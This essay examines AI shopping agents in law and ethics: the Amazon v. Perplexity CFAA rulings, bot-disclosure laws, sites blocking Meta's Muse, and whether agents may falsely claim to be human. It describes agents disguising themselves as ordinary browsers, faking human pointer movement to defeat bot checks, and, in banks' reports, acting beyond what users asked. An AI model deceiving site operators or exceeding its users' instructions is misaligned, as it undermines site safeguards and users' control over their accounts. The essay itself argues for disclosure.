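The shotgun makes the bank's decision easy to accept. But a bank might also throw out a polite, unarmed man with a borrowed key because it wanted customers to come in person and see the posters in the lobby. That reason is much worse, but under the 2016 decision the refusal would count just as much.

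The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the CFAA. Facebook won because it had told Power Ventures directly to stay out.

### The suit and the March injunction

Amazon did much the same with Perplexity, contacting its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September 2025. On 31 October Amazon's lawyer told him in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently" in Amazon's store. Amazon sued four days later under the CFAA and a similar California law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

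Judge Maxine Chesney heard the case in San Francisco. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) says the central question was whether the user's consent was enough or the site's terms prevailed. On 9 March 2026 she sided with Amazon. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and cited the Power Ventures decision to support her view that Amazon's refusal overrode the users' permission. Amazon met the $5,000 requirement by showing how many hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

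Chesney issued a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the customer data it had collected there. Perplexity asked her to require Amazon to post a $1 billion bond in case the injunction turned out to be wrong. She refused, and observed that Comet could still be used everywhere else on the web.

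The injunction never took effect. Chesney had delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### How the appeals court reasoned

Three judges heard the appeal in Seattle on 11 June. One of them, Eric Tung, suggested an analogy close to the one about the bank. Stockopedia reported him as saying that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. On that view, Amazon could have kept Perplexity out, as Facebook kept out Power Ventures.

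The panel decided on 4 August that the shopper had kept the key. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) set out the reasoning in Judge Milan Smith's opinion, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Amazon had to show that Perplexity accessed its computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a file or database.
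2. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. They only exchange screenshots and instructions with the shopper's machine, which makes every request to Amazon itself.
3. The assistant can't be the one that enters. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word covers people and organizations. However advanced the assistant may be, Smith wrote, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
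4. Perplexity doesn't use the assistant to enter either. The user enters, with the assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves" amount to entry.
5. Any doubt counts against liability. The same words of the CFAA apply in criminal cases, where courts read a truly ambiguous law in the defendant's favour. Smith also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

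The claim under California's law failed too, although that law also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, which could describe a company whose servers choose the next click. The panel said the question was still which person had accessed Amazon or caused the access, and that this person was the user.

The 2016 Power Ventures opinion was the main obstacle to this result, but the panel pointed out that it was mostly about authorization and hardly discussed access. The two companies' systems also worked differently. Cooley explains that Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

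The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a second precedent, from 2022, that was more helpful to Perplexity. BrandTotal offered a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and a trial judge found that the extension didn't access Meta's servers. Comet's assistant does more, since it clicks through the site and buys things, but in both cases the user's browser contacted the website.

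| Software | What it did | Whose machine contacted the site | Did the company behind it access the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures' service | Caused messages to go out on Facebook | The company's | Yes, though the court barely discussed the point |
| BrandTotal's extension | Collected data already on the user's computer | The user's | No |
| Comet's assistant | Browsed and bought at the user's request | The user's | Probably not |
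| An agent that runs on its maker's computers | Browses and buys at the user's request | The company's | Not decided |

### Why the user's computer can't be the whole answer

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Suppose a criminal takes control of a stranger's laptop and uses it to get into a bank's computers. The criminal, not the stranger, has broken in, even though none of the criminal's own machines contacted the bank. Sending commands through another person's computer can therefore count as access.

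The obvious difference is that a Comet user asks the assistant to shop. Smith also relied on this, noting that the assistant depends on the user's direction as well as Perplexity's instructions. So the user's request must matter to the result along with the route the data takes, though lawyers advising AI companies have mostly stressed the route. Wilson Sonsini tells AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit.

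Many agents do connect directly, including ChatGPT Agent and, by Meta's account, Muse. When either one visits a shop, the requests come from the company that runs it, as Facebook's came from Power Ventures. If the shop had sent that company a letter telling it to stay away, the 2016 decision might apply in full, and the user's permission wouldn't be enough.

The person buying running shoes would hardly notice the difference between the two kinds of agent. She wants the same pair from the same shop, and either way the software that chooses the clicks probably runs on a distant server. It makes sense for a law about breaking into computers to depend on which machine made the connection, but that is a poor guide to whether the shop has been wronged.

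Companies may also find it hard to predict how courts will treat new designs. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent would be accessing the site itself. Eric Goldman, commenting on the case alongside McCarthy, expects judges to examine what each company does to help its users, and to treat the company as the visitor once that help passes a limit that nobody can yet identify.

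### What Amazon can still do

In the August ruling, the panel found that Perplexity probably wasn't the visitor, so it didn't need to decide whether Perplexity had authorization. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a customer's permission overrides a site's refusal. The rule from Power Ventures still applies to any company that does enter a site's computers.

Smith wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and added in a footnote that the outcome doesn't impair Amazon's ability to control access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon can still ban undeclared agents in its contract with customers and enforce the ban like any other term. In March 2026, it introduced a similar rule requiring automated software used by businesses that sell on its site to identify itself.

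A site that loses under the CFAA can still win under its contract, as LinkedIn did against a data company called hiQ. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that hiQ probably did not violate the Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. But as Ropes & Gray recounts, a trial judge then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. That December, the two companies agreed to a judgment against hiQ for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

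But a contract binds only those who have agreed to it. Amazon's customers have accepted its Conditions of Use, but it is less clear that Perplexity has. The footnote therefore points Amazon towards its customers, who are less to blame than Perplexity. Goldman asks where the ruling leaves these users, and suggests that a web full of contractual barriers could expose people to lawsuits over ordinary browsing. Amazon has little reason to sue a customer for buying shoes, but it could close her account, which might worry her more.

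Amazon could bring other claims against Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini lists interference with Amazon's contracts, misuse of its property, and violation of the federal law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The last matters most for an agent facing a CAPTCHA, because a judge in 2007 thought Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA was probably such a lock.

On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the panel should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply one of the court's earlier decisions. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's complaint that the ruling "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter. The court rejected the request on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects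 Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case is now back in the trial court, where Amazon has changed its approach. On 21 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also relied on its Conditions of Use in its notice to customers whose Muse agents it had just blocked.

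The amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If the accusation is that those servers did connect to Amazon's, it disputes the fact on which the second step of the ruling rests. The panel took its account of how Comet works largely from the brief by EFF and its allies. EFF quotes the court as finding that this brief "articulates the nature of the system most clearly". Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that the panel thought the description matched what both companies had said. Amazon will therefore have to explain why it didn't object sooner. But the August ruling was preliminary, and new evidence could change the outcome.

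### Acts that nobody else can do for you

Two rules from the law of agency apply to gates, but only by analogy, because that law treats software as its user's tool and not as an agent. Both are in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American courts often consult. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it in 2006.

Under section 3.04, some acts can't be delegated, and an agent who performs one has not performed it for the principal. A woman can send her brother to collect a parcel, but if he takes her driving test for her, she still hasn't passed one, even if he told the examiner exactly what he was doing.

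If ticking "I am not a robot" can't be delegated to software, an agent's tick doesn't count. The shop could treat the check as unfinished and ask the shopper to do it herself, without having to show that anybody lied. This modest consequence would suit a shop whose only objection to the agent is that it can't pass the check.

It is harder to decide whether passing a CAPTCHA is like passing a driving test. A driving test is about one particular person, whereas a CAPTCHA is meant to show only that some human is there. If the shopper's brother solved the puzzle for her, the shop would have learned what it wanted to know. This is why services can hire workers to solve CAPTCHAs for others. The task can be delegated to any person, but not to a machine. Agency law has no ready category for such a task because it assumes that whoever does the job is a person.

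Other checks, like the driving test, must be completed by the person themselves. A bank may ask for a fingerprint, or require a video call before it opens an account, to confirm that it is dealing with that customer. Neither an AI agent nor another person can do this for them.

An agreement can also require someone to act in person, as when an orchestra hires a particular soloist. Amazon could require in its terms that customers complete certain checks themselves. An agent's tick would then not count, at least for customers who knew about the rule. It is a separate question whether Amazon could reasonably demand this of a blind customer faced with a picture puzzle.

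### Hiding the principal and denying there is one

Agency law also covers people who hide whom they work for. A famous collector may send an assistant to buy a painting because the gallery would raise the price if it knew who wanted it. The assistant can usually buy it in his own name without mentioning the collector, who is then bound by the contract and can normally enforce it.

The rule is different if the gallery asks the assistant whether he is buying for someone else and he says no. Under section 6.11 of the Restatement, the gallery may then cancel the sale if he or the collector had notice that the gallery would not have sold to her.

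This matches the distinction between staying silent and giving a false answer. It somewhat supports the view that an agent may pass a gate that scores it in the background but may not tick the "I'm not a robot" box.

The two kinds of agent hide different things, though. The gallery knows the assistant but not the collector, who will own the painting and owe the money. The shoe shop knows the customer, whose name and card are on the order, but doesn't know that software is placing it. The shopper's secret is less serious for the sale itself because the shop has the right debtor and address, though it may still care about the higher risk of a mistaken order.

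Section 6.11 also gives less protection than the honest-answer position would. The assistant's denial is false whoever hears it, but the gallery can cancel only if it would have refused the collector and either the collector or the assistant had notice of that. Applied to gates, the rule would help Amazon, which had told Perplexity that it didn't want undeclared agents, but not a small shop that installed a checkbox to stop spam and would gladly have sold shoes to anyone's software. The rule is better read as settling who may back out of a deal, since courts don't cancel a sale over every lie told along the way. That makes it weak support for a defender of agents who argues that a false tick matters only where the site objects to agents.

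### Laws that make bots identify themselves

Some governments already require AI systems to disclose what they are, mostly to protect people from mistaking a machine for a human.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", meaning human beings. Since 2 August 2026, makers of these systems have had to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Neither a CAPTCHA nor the company that installed it is a natural person, so Article 50 gives a website no right to a true answer from a shopping agent about whether it is human.

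The article may apply once an agent starts writing to people. If the shopper's agent complains to a customer service employee about a late delivery, that employee is someone the AI Act is meant to protect, as is the woman on the dating site who has spent three evenings talking to a man's software. Her case is strongest if a company sold the software for writing to dates. A general-purpose browser used this way is harder to classify, because the duty depends on the system's intended purpose.

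California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to interact with another person online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". It defines a person to include companies, so it could protect Amazon. But it applies only if the bot's user also intends to deceive the other side about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A delegated agent would rarely meet these conditions. For example, a shopper whose agent orders shoes at the listed price isn't deceiving the shop about the order.

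The law also defines a bot as an online account where all or nearly all of the actions are not the result of a person. An account that its owner has used by hand for years and now sometimes shares with an agent probably doesn't qualify. The California legislature had in mind fake accounts that promote products or candidates. An automated account that a café owner set up to praise her own coffee would be much closer to that.

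Neither law requires an agent to give a true answer at an ordinary checkout, so the six banks that want a legal duty to disclose agents in payments are asking for a new requirement.

### What the courts have not had to decide

Comet's use of Chrome's user-agent string was central to Amazon's complaint but did not affect the August ruling. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Perplexity is not liable under the CFAA, whether or not its assistant identifies itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute called the ruling "a win for user control", which is fair, but the ruling does not support disguising an assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. The case also did not involve an agent ticking a CAPTCHA box.

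The shopper's tick can be false even if she makes it herself, through her agent. The phrase "a tool, not a person" may seem to support the defence that the tick is hers, though Smith confined the holding to access under the CFAA. Politicians use machines to sign letters, and the signature is still the politician's own, but if the letter ends "I have signed each of these by hand", that statement is false. The robot checkbox is there to find out how the visitor is operating the page, and the shopper's tick can misdescribe that.

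The rulings also deal only with the site, the user and the company that makes the agent. Fans who lose tickets to faster software, and members of a dating site who want to meet people, were not parties to either case. Smith did consider the public interest, and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". But he was considering an order against probably lawful conduct by a shopping assistant, on a site where goods rarely run out.

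The courts' rules also don't separate good reasons for refusal from bad ones. Under Power Ventures, a site's letter has the same force whether the site fears thieves or wants to protect its advertising, and a term in Amazon's Conditions of Use would not need a good motive to be valid. The delegated-human argument assumes, by contrast, that only certain harms can justify a gate. Anyone deciding whether an agent may mislead a site has to take a view on that assumption, though a judge can rule on a contract without doing so.

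## Whether a site that will turn agents away is still owed the truth

A site may refuse an agent only because the agent identified itself as software. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which fetches live web pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, gives that name to the sites it visits. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon listed ChatGPT-User in its robots.txt, the file that names the bots a site doesn't want. Bots can ignore the file, so it keeps out only those that use their real names and obey it. In Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare's free controls probably caught Manus because it also identified itself.

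Suppose the shop that sells the running shoes turns away every agent that identifies itself as an agent, only because agents don't look at advertisements. The shopper may reasonably ask why her agent should tell the shop the one fact it needs to refuse her.

### The refusals of autumn 2026

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, in September 2026, days after its launch. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and that it had first asked Meta to take Amazon out of the assistant altogether. Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). TechSpot reported that customers who send Muse to Amazon now get a pop-up saying it isn't authorized to use the site. Amazon's complaint about transparency was that Muse shopped without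 disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it.

Amazon based the block on its Conditions of Use. Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon had few other tools. Muse had no user-agent name of its own for Amazon to list in robots.txt, and the Ninth Circuit had ruled against Amazon's use of hacking law a month earlier.

By mid-October, companies in travel, banking and local reviews were refusing agents too. The table draws on The Verge's October report, which Slashdot excerpted, and on two accounts of the banks' rules, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) and *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026).

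| Company | What it refuses | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Muse and, by users' accounts, agents from OpenAI, xAI and Instinct | Shopping by hand or with Amazon's own assistant |
| Yelp | Agents that don't pay | Agents that pay for its data licensing programme |
| Delta Air Lines | Bookings by agents | Bookings by hand |
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents in customers' accounts | Data sharing that the customer authorizes through approved companies |
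| Charles Schwab | Agents in customers' accounts | Use by the customer in person |
| Citi | Agents that log in or make transactions | Read-only access through approved companies |
| Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy | – | Shopping by Muse, under partnerships with Meta |

Yelp explained its rule to TechCrunch, which reported on 6 October that the next hurdle for companies that make agents was getting websites to admit them. Users also said that some sites, including Cars.com and Amtrak, had worked with their agents and then stopped. Some of these failures may be accidental. Even a partnership doesn't guarantee entry. Owen (2026) notes in *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work* that some Muse users had trouble checking out at Walmart, which had agreed to admit Muse.

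Meta replies that turning away an agent means turning away its customer. That is a warning about lost business, and it doesn't show that a shop has to admit anyone.

Meta's warning is also an argument for disclosure. If agents bring paying customers, shops have a reason to welcome them, but a shop that mistakes agents for ordinary visitors can't tell which sales came through them. Walmart can count what Muse's users spend there and decide whether the partnership is worth keeping.

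### How Muse appeared to the sites it visited

Of Meta's two documents about Muse, only the engineering post states that Muse browses the web as the user's own activity, according to *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (Manic, 2026). By Meta's account, Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers, so a shop receives a visit from Meta's machines that Meta treats as the shopper's. The shopper might find that description natural, since Muse is running her errand.

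Tom Loosemore ran a small trial about a week after Amazon's block. Muse used the ordinary pages of his bin-collection site and didn't identify itself as an agent, even though an interface for programs and a server for AI agents were available.

Loosemore built the site partly to learn how agents behave and didn't want to keep them out, so the risk of being turned away there can't explain why Muse stayed silent. Muse may use web pages everywhere because most sites offer nothing else. Loosemore suspects that Meta may want to avoid liability. He also points to others who looked more closely and concluded that Muse takes extra steps to hide, which his own single trial can't establish.

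Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol and began signing some of Muse's requests within a month of Amazon's block. Hong reported that when Fortune asked about the banks' refusals, Meta pointed to the protocol. The timing fits the idea that refusals push companies towards disclosure, though Meta must have been working on the protocol before Amazon's block.

### Harm, revenue and rivals

Sites refuse agents mainly to prevent harm, protect their income, or keep out a competitor. Most of the companies in the table probably have more than one of these reasons.

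Banks have the best case that blocking agents prevents harm. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that letting in just any outside agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". According to Sunil, Axios reported that several banks had found agents in customers' accounts attempting things their users didn't seem to have asked for, although Morgan Stanley said it hadn't seen any rogue agents on its own platforms. Hong describes a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organizations and steal more than 600,000 card records. That campaign is a reason to fear criminals' agents, but it is little evidence about the risk from an agent that a customer sends to pay her gas bill.

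Banks also make money from customers who leave cash in accounts that pay little interest. According to Sunil, the Financial Times reported that banks worry about agents moving this money to accounts that pay more. Suppose a customer keeps $20,000 in an account that pays 0.1% a year when another bank offers 4%. She gives up $780 a year in interest. An agent with the power to transfer money could move it to the other bank overnight.

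Many banks are considering read-only access for agents, which would protect a customer from a hijacked agent that tries to empty her account. It would also protect the bank from a helpful agent that tries to get her a better rate, so nobody can work out the bank's motive from the rule alone.

A better test is whether a site accepts a safeguard that would remove the harm it complains about. Scalable Capital, a German bank, lets customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but the customer has to approve each trade and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. A bank that feared only unauthorized payments could let an agent prepare a transfer and ask the customer to confirm it. If it refused, its concern for security would be harder to believe.

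Yelp's rule against agents protects its income from selling access to its reviews. Neely calls the rule "a price list, not a principle", because Yelp lets agents in for the right fee. That doesn't make the rule unfair. An agent that reads the reviews under a false description takes for free what other companies pay for, and its maker is like an adult who buys a child's ticket for the train.

A shop's advertisements are different, because the shopper pays for the shoes with money. If her agent lies to the shop, she misses a sales pitch but still pays for what she gets, whereas lying to Yelp lets her use the site without viewing the ads that fund it.

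Amazon may have all three reasons for refusing. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot. In May 2026 it added its own AI assistant, Alexa for Shopping, to its search bar, where the assistant answers some customers' queries by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Muse competes with this assistant. Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* reported that Amazon had also barred crawlers from Google, Meta, Mistral and Huawei, and that the analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas saw this as an attempt to stop AI companies from training on its data.

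None of this shows that Amazon's stated concerns are insincere, since a company can fear for both its customers' passwords and its advertising. But Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, which suggests that Muse wouldn't have been let in just for declaring itself. In its statement about Perplexity's Comet, Amazon also asks that agents "operate openly" and respect a site's decision not to take part. An agent that operates openly makes it much easier for Amazon to enforce that decision.

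Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly with the restaurants they take orders for. The comparison fits Muse in one way, because a large company is arranging purchases from many sellers and would like customers to start with its app. But a shop that admits a shopper's agent still ships the order to the customer as usual, without the drivers, prices and complaints that a restaurant has to deal with when it accepts a delivery app.

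### Constant, Kant and the murderer at the door

Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries over whether people owe the truth to someone who will misuse it. In *On Political Reactions* (1797), the Swiss-born writer Benjamin Constant attacked the view that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is hiding in your house. He ascribed this view to "a German philosopher". Constant argued that every duty corresponds to somebody's right, so people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

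Constant thought that an absolute duty to tell the truth would make society impossible, but he didn't defend lying in general, because he also thought people couldn't do without the principle of truthfulness. He wanted a rule for applying that principle, and he based the rule on the rights of the person asking.

Immanuel Kant accepted that he was the philosopher in question and replied the same year, in an essay usually translated as *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*. His answer has three parts:

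1. A "right to the truth" is a confused idea. Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, so nobody can grant or withhold a right to its truth. What a speaker controls is whether to say what they believe.
2. When people can't avoid making a statement, they owe truthfulness to everyone, whatever the cost. A lie may do no harm to the person who hears it, but it weakens trust in statements generally, and contracts depend on that trust.
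3. Someone who lies becomes answerable for what follows, even if they couldn't foresee it. If you tell the murderer that your friend has gone out, and the friend has in fact slipped out of a window and meets him in the street, you share the blame.

Few people can accept Kant's conclusion about the murderer. His reasons are easier to accept when only a pair of shoes is at stake.

### A shop that wants its advertisements seen

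Under Constant's rule, the shop's right to know whether a visitor is an agent depends on its right to refuse agents. If it may refuse them, it is hard to argue that it has no right to learn which visitors are agents. Someone who relies on Constant to defend the shopper therefore has to show that the refusal is wrongful. The shop would use a true answer against her, for a reason that does her no good, but showing that the refusal is selfish isn't enough.

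This is difficult to argue for an ordinary shoe shop. Selling advertising space is lawful, and a shop may design its aisles to lead customers past things they didn't come for. The harm to the shopper is also small, whereas Constant was thinking of a truth that would get a man killed. If the sponsored listings would tempt her to spend $12 more on the same shoes, she can scroll past them.

Constant's argument is stronger against a dominant marketplace that shuts out rival assistants to favour its own. Competition law sometimes forbids that kind of exclusion, and a company has no right to information it wants only for an unlawful purpose. The argument is also stronger for a blind shopper who can't complete a shop's picture puzzle herself. If the shop blocks her agent and offers no test she can pass, it has shut her out completely, and anyone who thinks she has a right to shop there may doubt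 that the shop is owed a truthful answer from her agent.

Even in these cases, somebody has to judge the site's motive, which the agent can't see. In practice the company that makes the agent would decide once for millions of visits. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and competes with Amazon for shoppers' attention, so it is poorly placed to rule that Amazon's reasons are bad. If a bad motive cancelled the duty to answer truthfully, every maker of agents would have an incentive to find bad motives. A shop really worried about stolen cards would get the same false answer as one protecting its advertising.

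Kant's view avoids this problem because the shop's motives don't affect the duty to be truthful. An agent must not tick "I am not a robot", whether the shop fears thieves or wants people to see its advertisements. His point about consequences also applies, since a company whose agent claimed to be human can't fairly blame the shop for failing to confirm a mistaken order.

Kant's duty of truthfulness is also less demanding at a checkout than in his example of the murderer at the door. He was discussing a statement the speaker can't avoid making, but an agent can nearly always avoid ticking a box. It can stop, tell the shopper about the box, and let her decide what to do. The duty also doesn't require an agent to volunteer that it is an agent.

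Kant may have allowed some misleading conduct. According to students' notes of his earlier lectures on ethics, he said that a man may pack his luggage so that people think he is leaving on a journey, because they have no right to a declaration of his plans. By the same reasoning, an agent that moves its pointer in a human-like way makes no declaration and tells no lie. But this leaves out what makes the agent's conduct objectionable. People who watch a man pack are guessing at his private affairs, while a site measures pointer movements to find out whether its own visitors are human, and an agent that fakes those movements has been built to make the result wrong.

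In *The Right to Lie*, a 1986 article, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that one of Kant's own principles permits lying to a deceiver in order to defeat the deception. The murderer at the door counts as a deceiver because he normally hides what he intends. A defender of agents might apply this argument to a site whose operator claims to block agents for security but really does so because of advertising. But the operator still sincerely wants to know whether a visitor is automated. The false reason misleads the public about why the site refuses agents. The remedy is to expose the real reason, which falsely ticking the box does not do.

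Someone could reject both Constant's rule and Kant's, and hold that a lie is permissible only when it prevents a serious harm that can't be prevented honestly. This view permits lying to the murderer, who leaves no time to call for help, but not to the shoe shop, because the shopper stands to lose little and has other ways to get her shoes.

A site's reason for turning agents away should still affect how much an agent has to volunteer. An airline that may have to refund a mistaken booking has a good claim to know that software made it. A shop that only wants an audience for its advertisements has no such claim, so it seems permissible for the agent to stay silent until the shop clearly makes disclosure a condition of entry. If the shop asks directly, its poor motive gives the agent a reason to decline to answer, but not to lie.

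### Leaving

The shopper can buy her shoes elsewhere. Ginzburg (2026) warns businesses in *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend* that agents don't complain when a site turns them away, but stop sending it customers. Ginzburg founded an AI company, so he has an interest in businesses believing this, but the mechanism is plausible because an agent comparing ten shops can drop one without the shopper noticing.

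Being turned away can also cost the agent's user money. If a shop that refuses agents sells a pair of shoes for $89 and the cheapest shop that admits agents charges $97, she pays $8 more for the convenience of using one, perhaps without knowing it. An agent that leaves should tell her which shops it couldn't enter, so she can decide whether the saving is worth visiting those sites herself.

Leaving a site is harder when it has no close substitute. A customer whose bank bars agents would have to move her salary, bills and savings to avoid the rule, and a traveller may live near an airport where only Delta flies to the city she needs. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok agent, responded to reports that Amazon was blocking it by suggesting he might start a competitor, but Grok's users can't do that.

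### Handing the step to the user

The agent can find the shoes, fill the basket and leave the CAPTCHA box for the shopper to tick. She loses a minute or two, and she has to be near a screen when the agent reaches the box. If the agent runs overnight to catch a sale, the shoes may be sold out by morning.

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that a human should be "in the loop" to authorize money leaving an account, Sunil reported. Interrupting the person is probably worth it for large or irreversible payments.

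Whether her tick is honest also depends on what happens afterwards. If the box guards only the payment, she can tick it, check the order and pay. If it guards the whole visit and the shop has said that it admits only people, she would mislead the shop by ticking the box and then giving the agent control for the next half hour. Her tick would be literally true, but she would be using it to get software past a rule against software. At such a shop, she could honestly have the agent research the shoes elsewhere and do everything on the shop's own pages herself.

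A blind shopper faced with a picture puzzle would need to ask someone for help, and would lose privacy and independence as well as time. She might ask the shop to take her order by phone, if it has staff to answer.

### Using an approved channel

Muse's users can shop openly at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents. Approved channels also exist for financial data. Hong reported that Muse connects to accounts through Plaid, a company that passes on balances, transactions and investment holdings with the customer's permission. Cloudflare expects credentials to make access even easier for legitimate agents.

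The main drawback of these channels for the user is less choice. A shopper whose agent can buy from only a few partners may get the best shoes those partners sell and never hear of a better pair. The agent's maker may also favor partners that pay it, which would bring back sponsored listings in a form that is harder to notice. If the maker has to pay for access, as at Yelp, it will probably pass the cost on to its users.

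An approved channel may also do less than the user wants. With read-only access, a customer's agent can find that she is losing $780 a year in interest, but she has to move the money herself. Sharing her data exposes it to one more company, though this is usually safer than giving the agent her password.

Some sites will never offer a channel for agents. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, which proposes a file stating what agents may do on a site, concedes that some sites will not accept the trade-off, partly because of how they are funded. The makers of agents also have to use the channels that exist. Muse skipped two free ones on Loosemore's site.

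### Contesting the rule

Perplexity contested Amazon's refusal in court and won on appeal in August 2026, nine months after Amazon sued, though the case still isn't finished. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise retailers, called the decision an "early and influential guidepost" for companies dealing with other firms' agents. A well-funded company can realistically fight a case like this, but no shopper would spend nine months in court over running shoes.

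A shopper whose agent is turned away can complain to a regulator by filling in a form, which may take her an hour. A competition authority could investigate whether a marketplace blocks rival assistants to protect its own, and a disability complaint might force a shop to replace a picture puzzle. An investigation can last for years and won't get her the shoes she wants in the meantime. But a successful complaint changes the rule for everyone, while an agent that falsely ticks a box to say it is human helps only one shopper.

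Open refusals also give a regulator something to investigate. If Muse identifies itself as an agent and a marketplace turns it away 100,000 times, Meta can produce the records, and the marketplace has to explain why it refused customers who were ready to pay. If Muse gets in by posing as its users, there are no refusals to record, and the marketplace can tell the regulator that hardly any customers have asked to use an agent.
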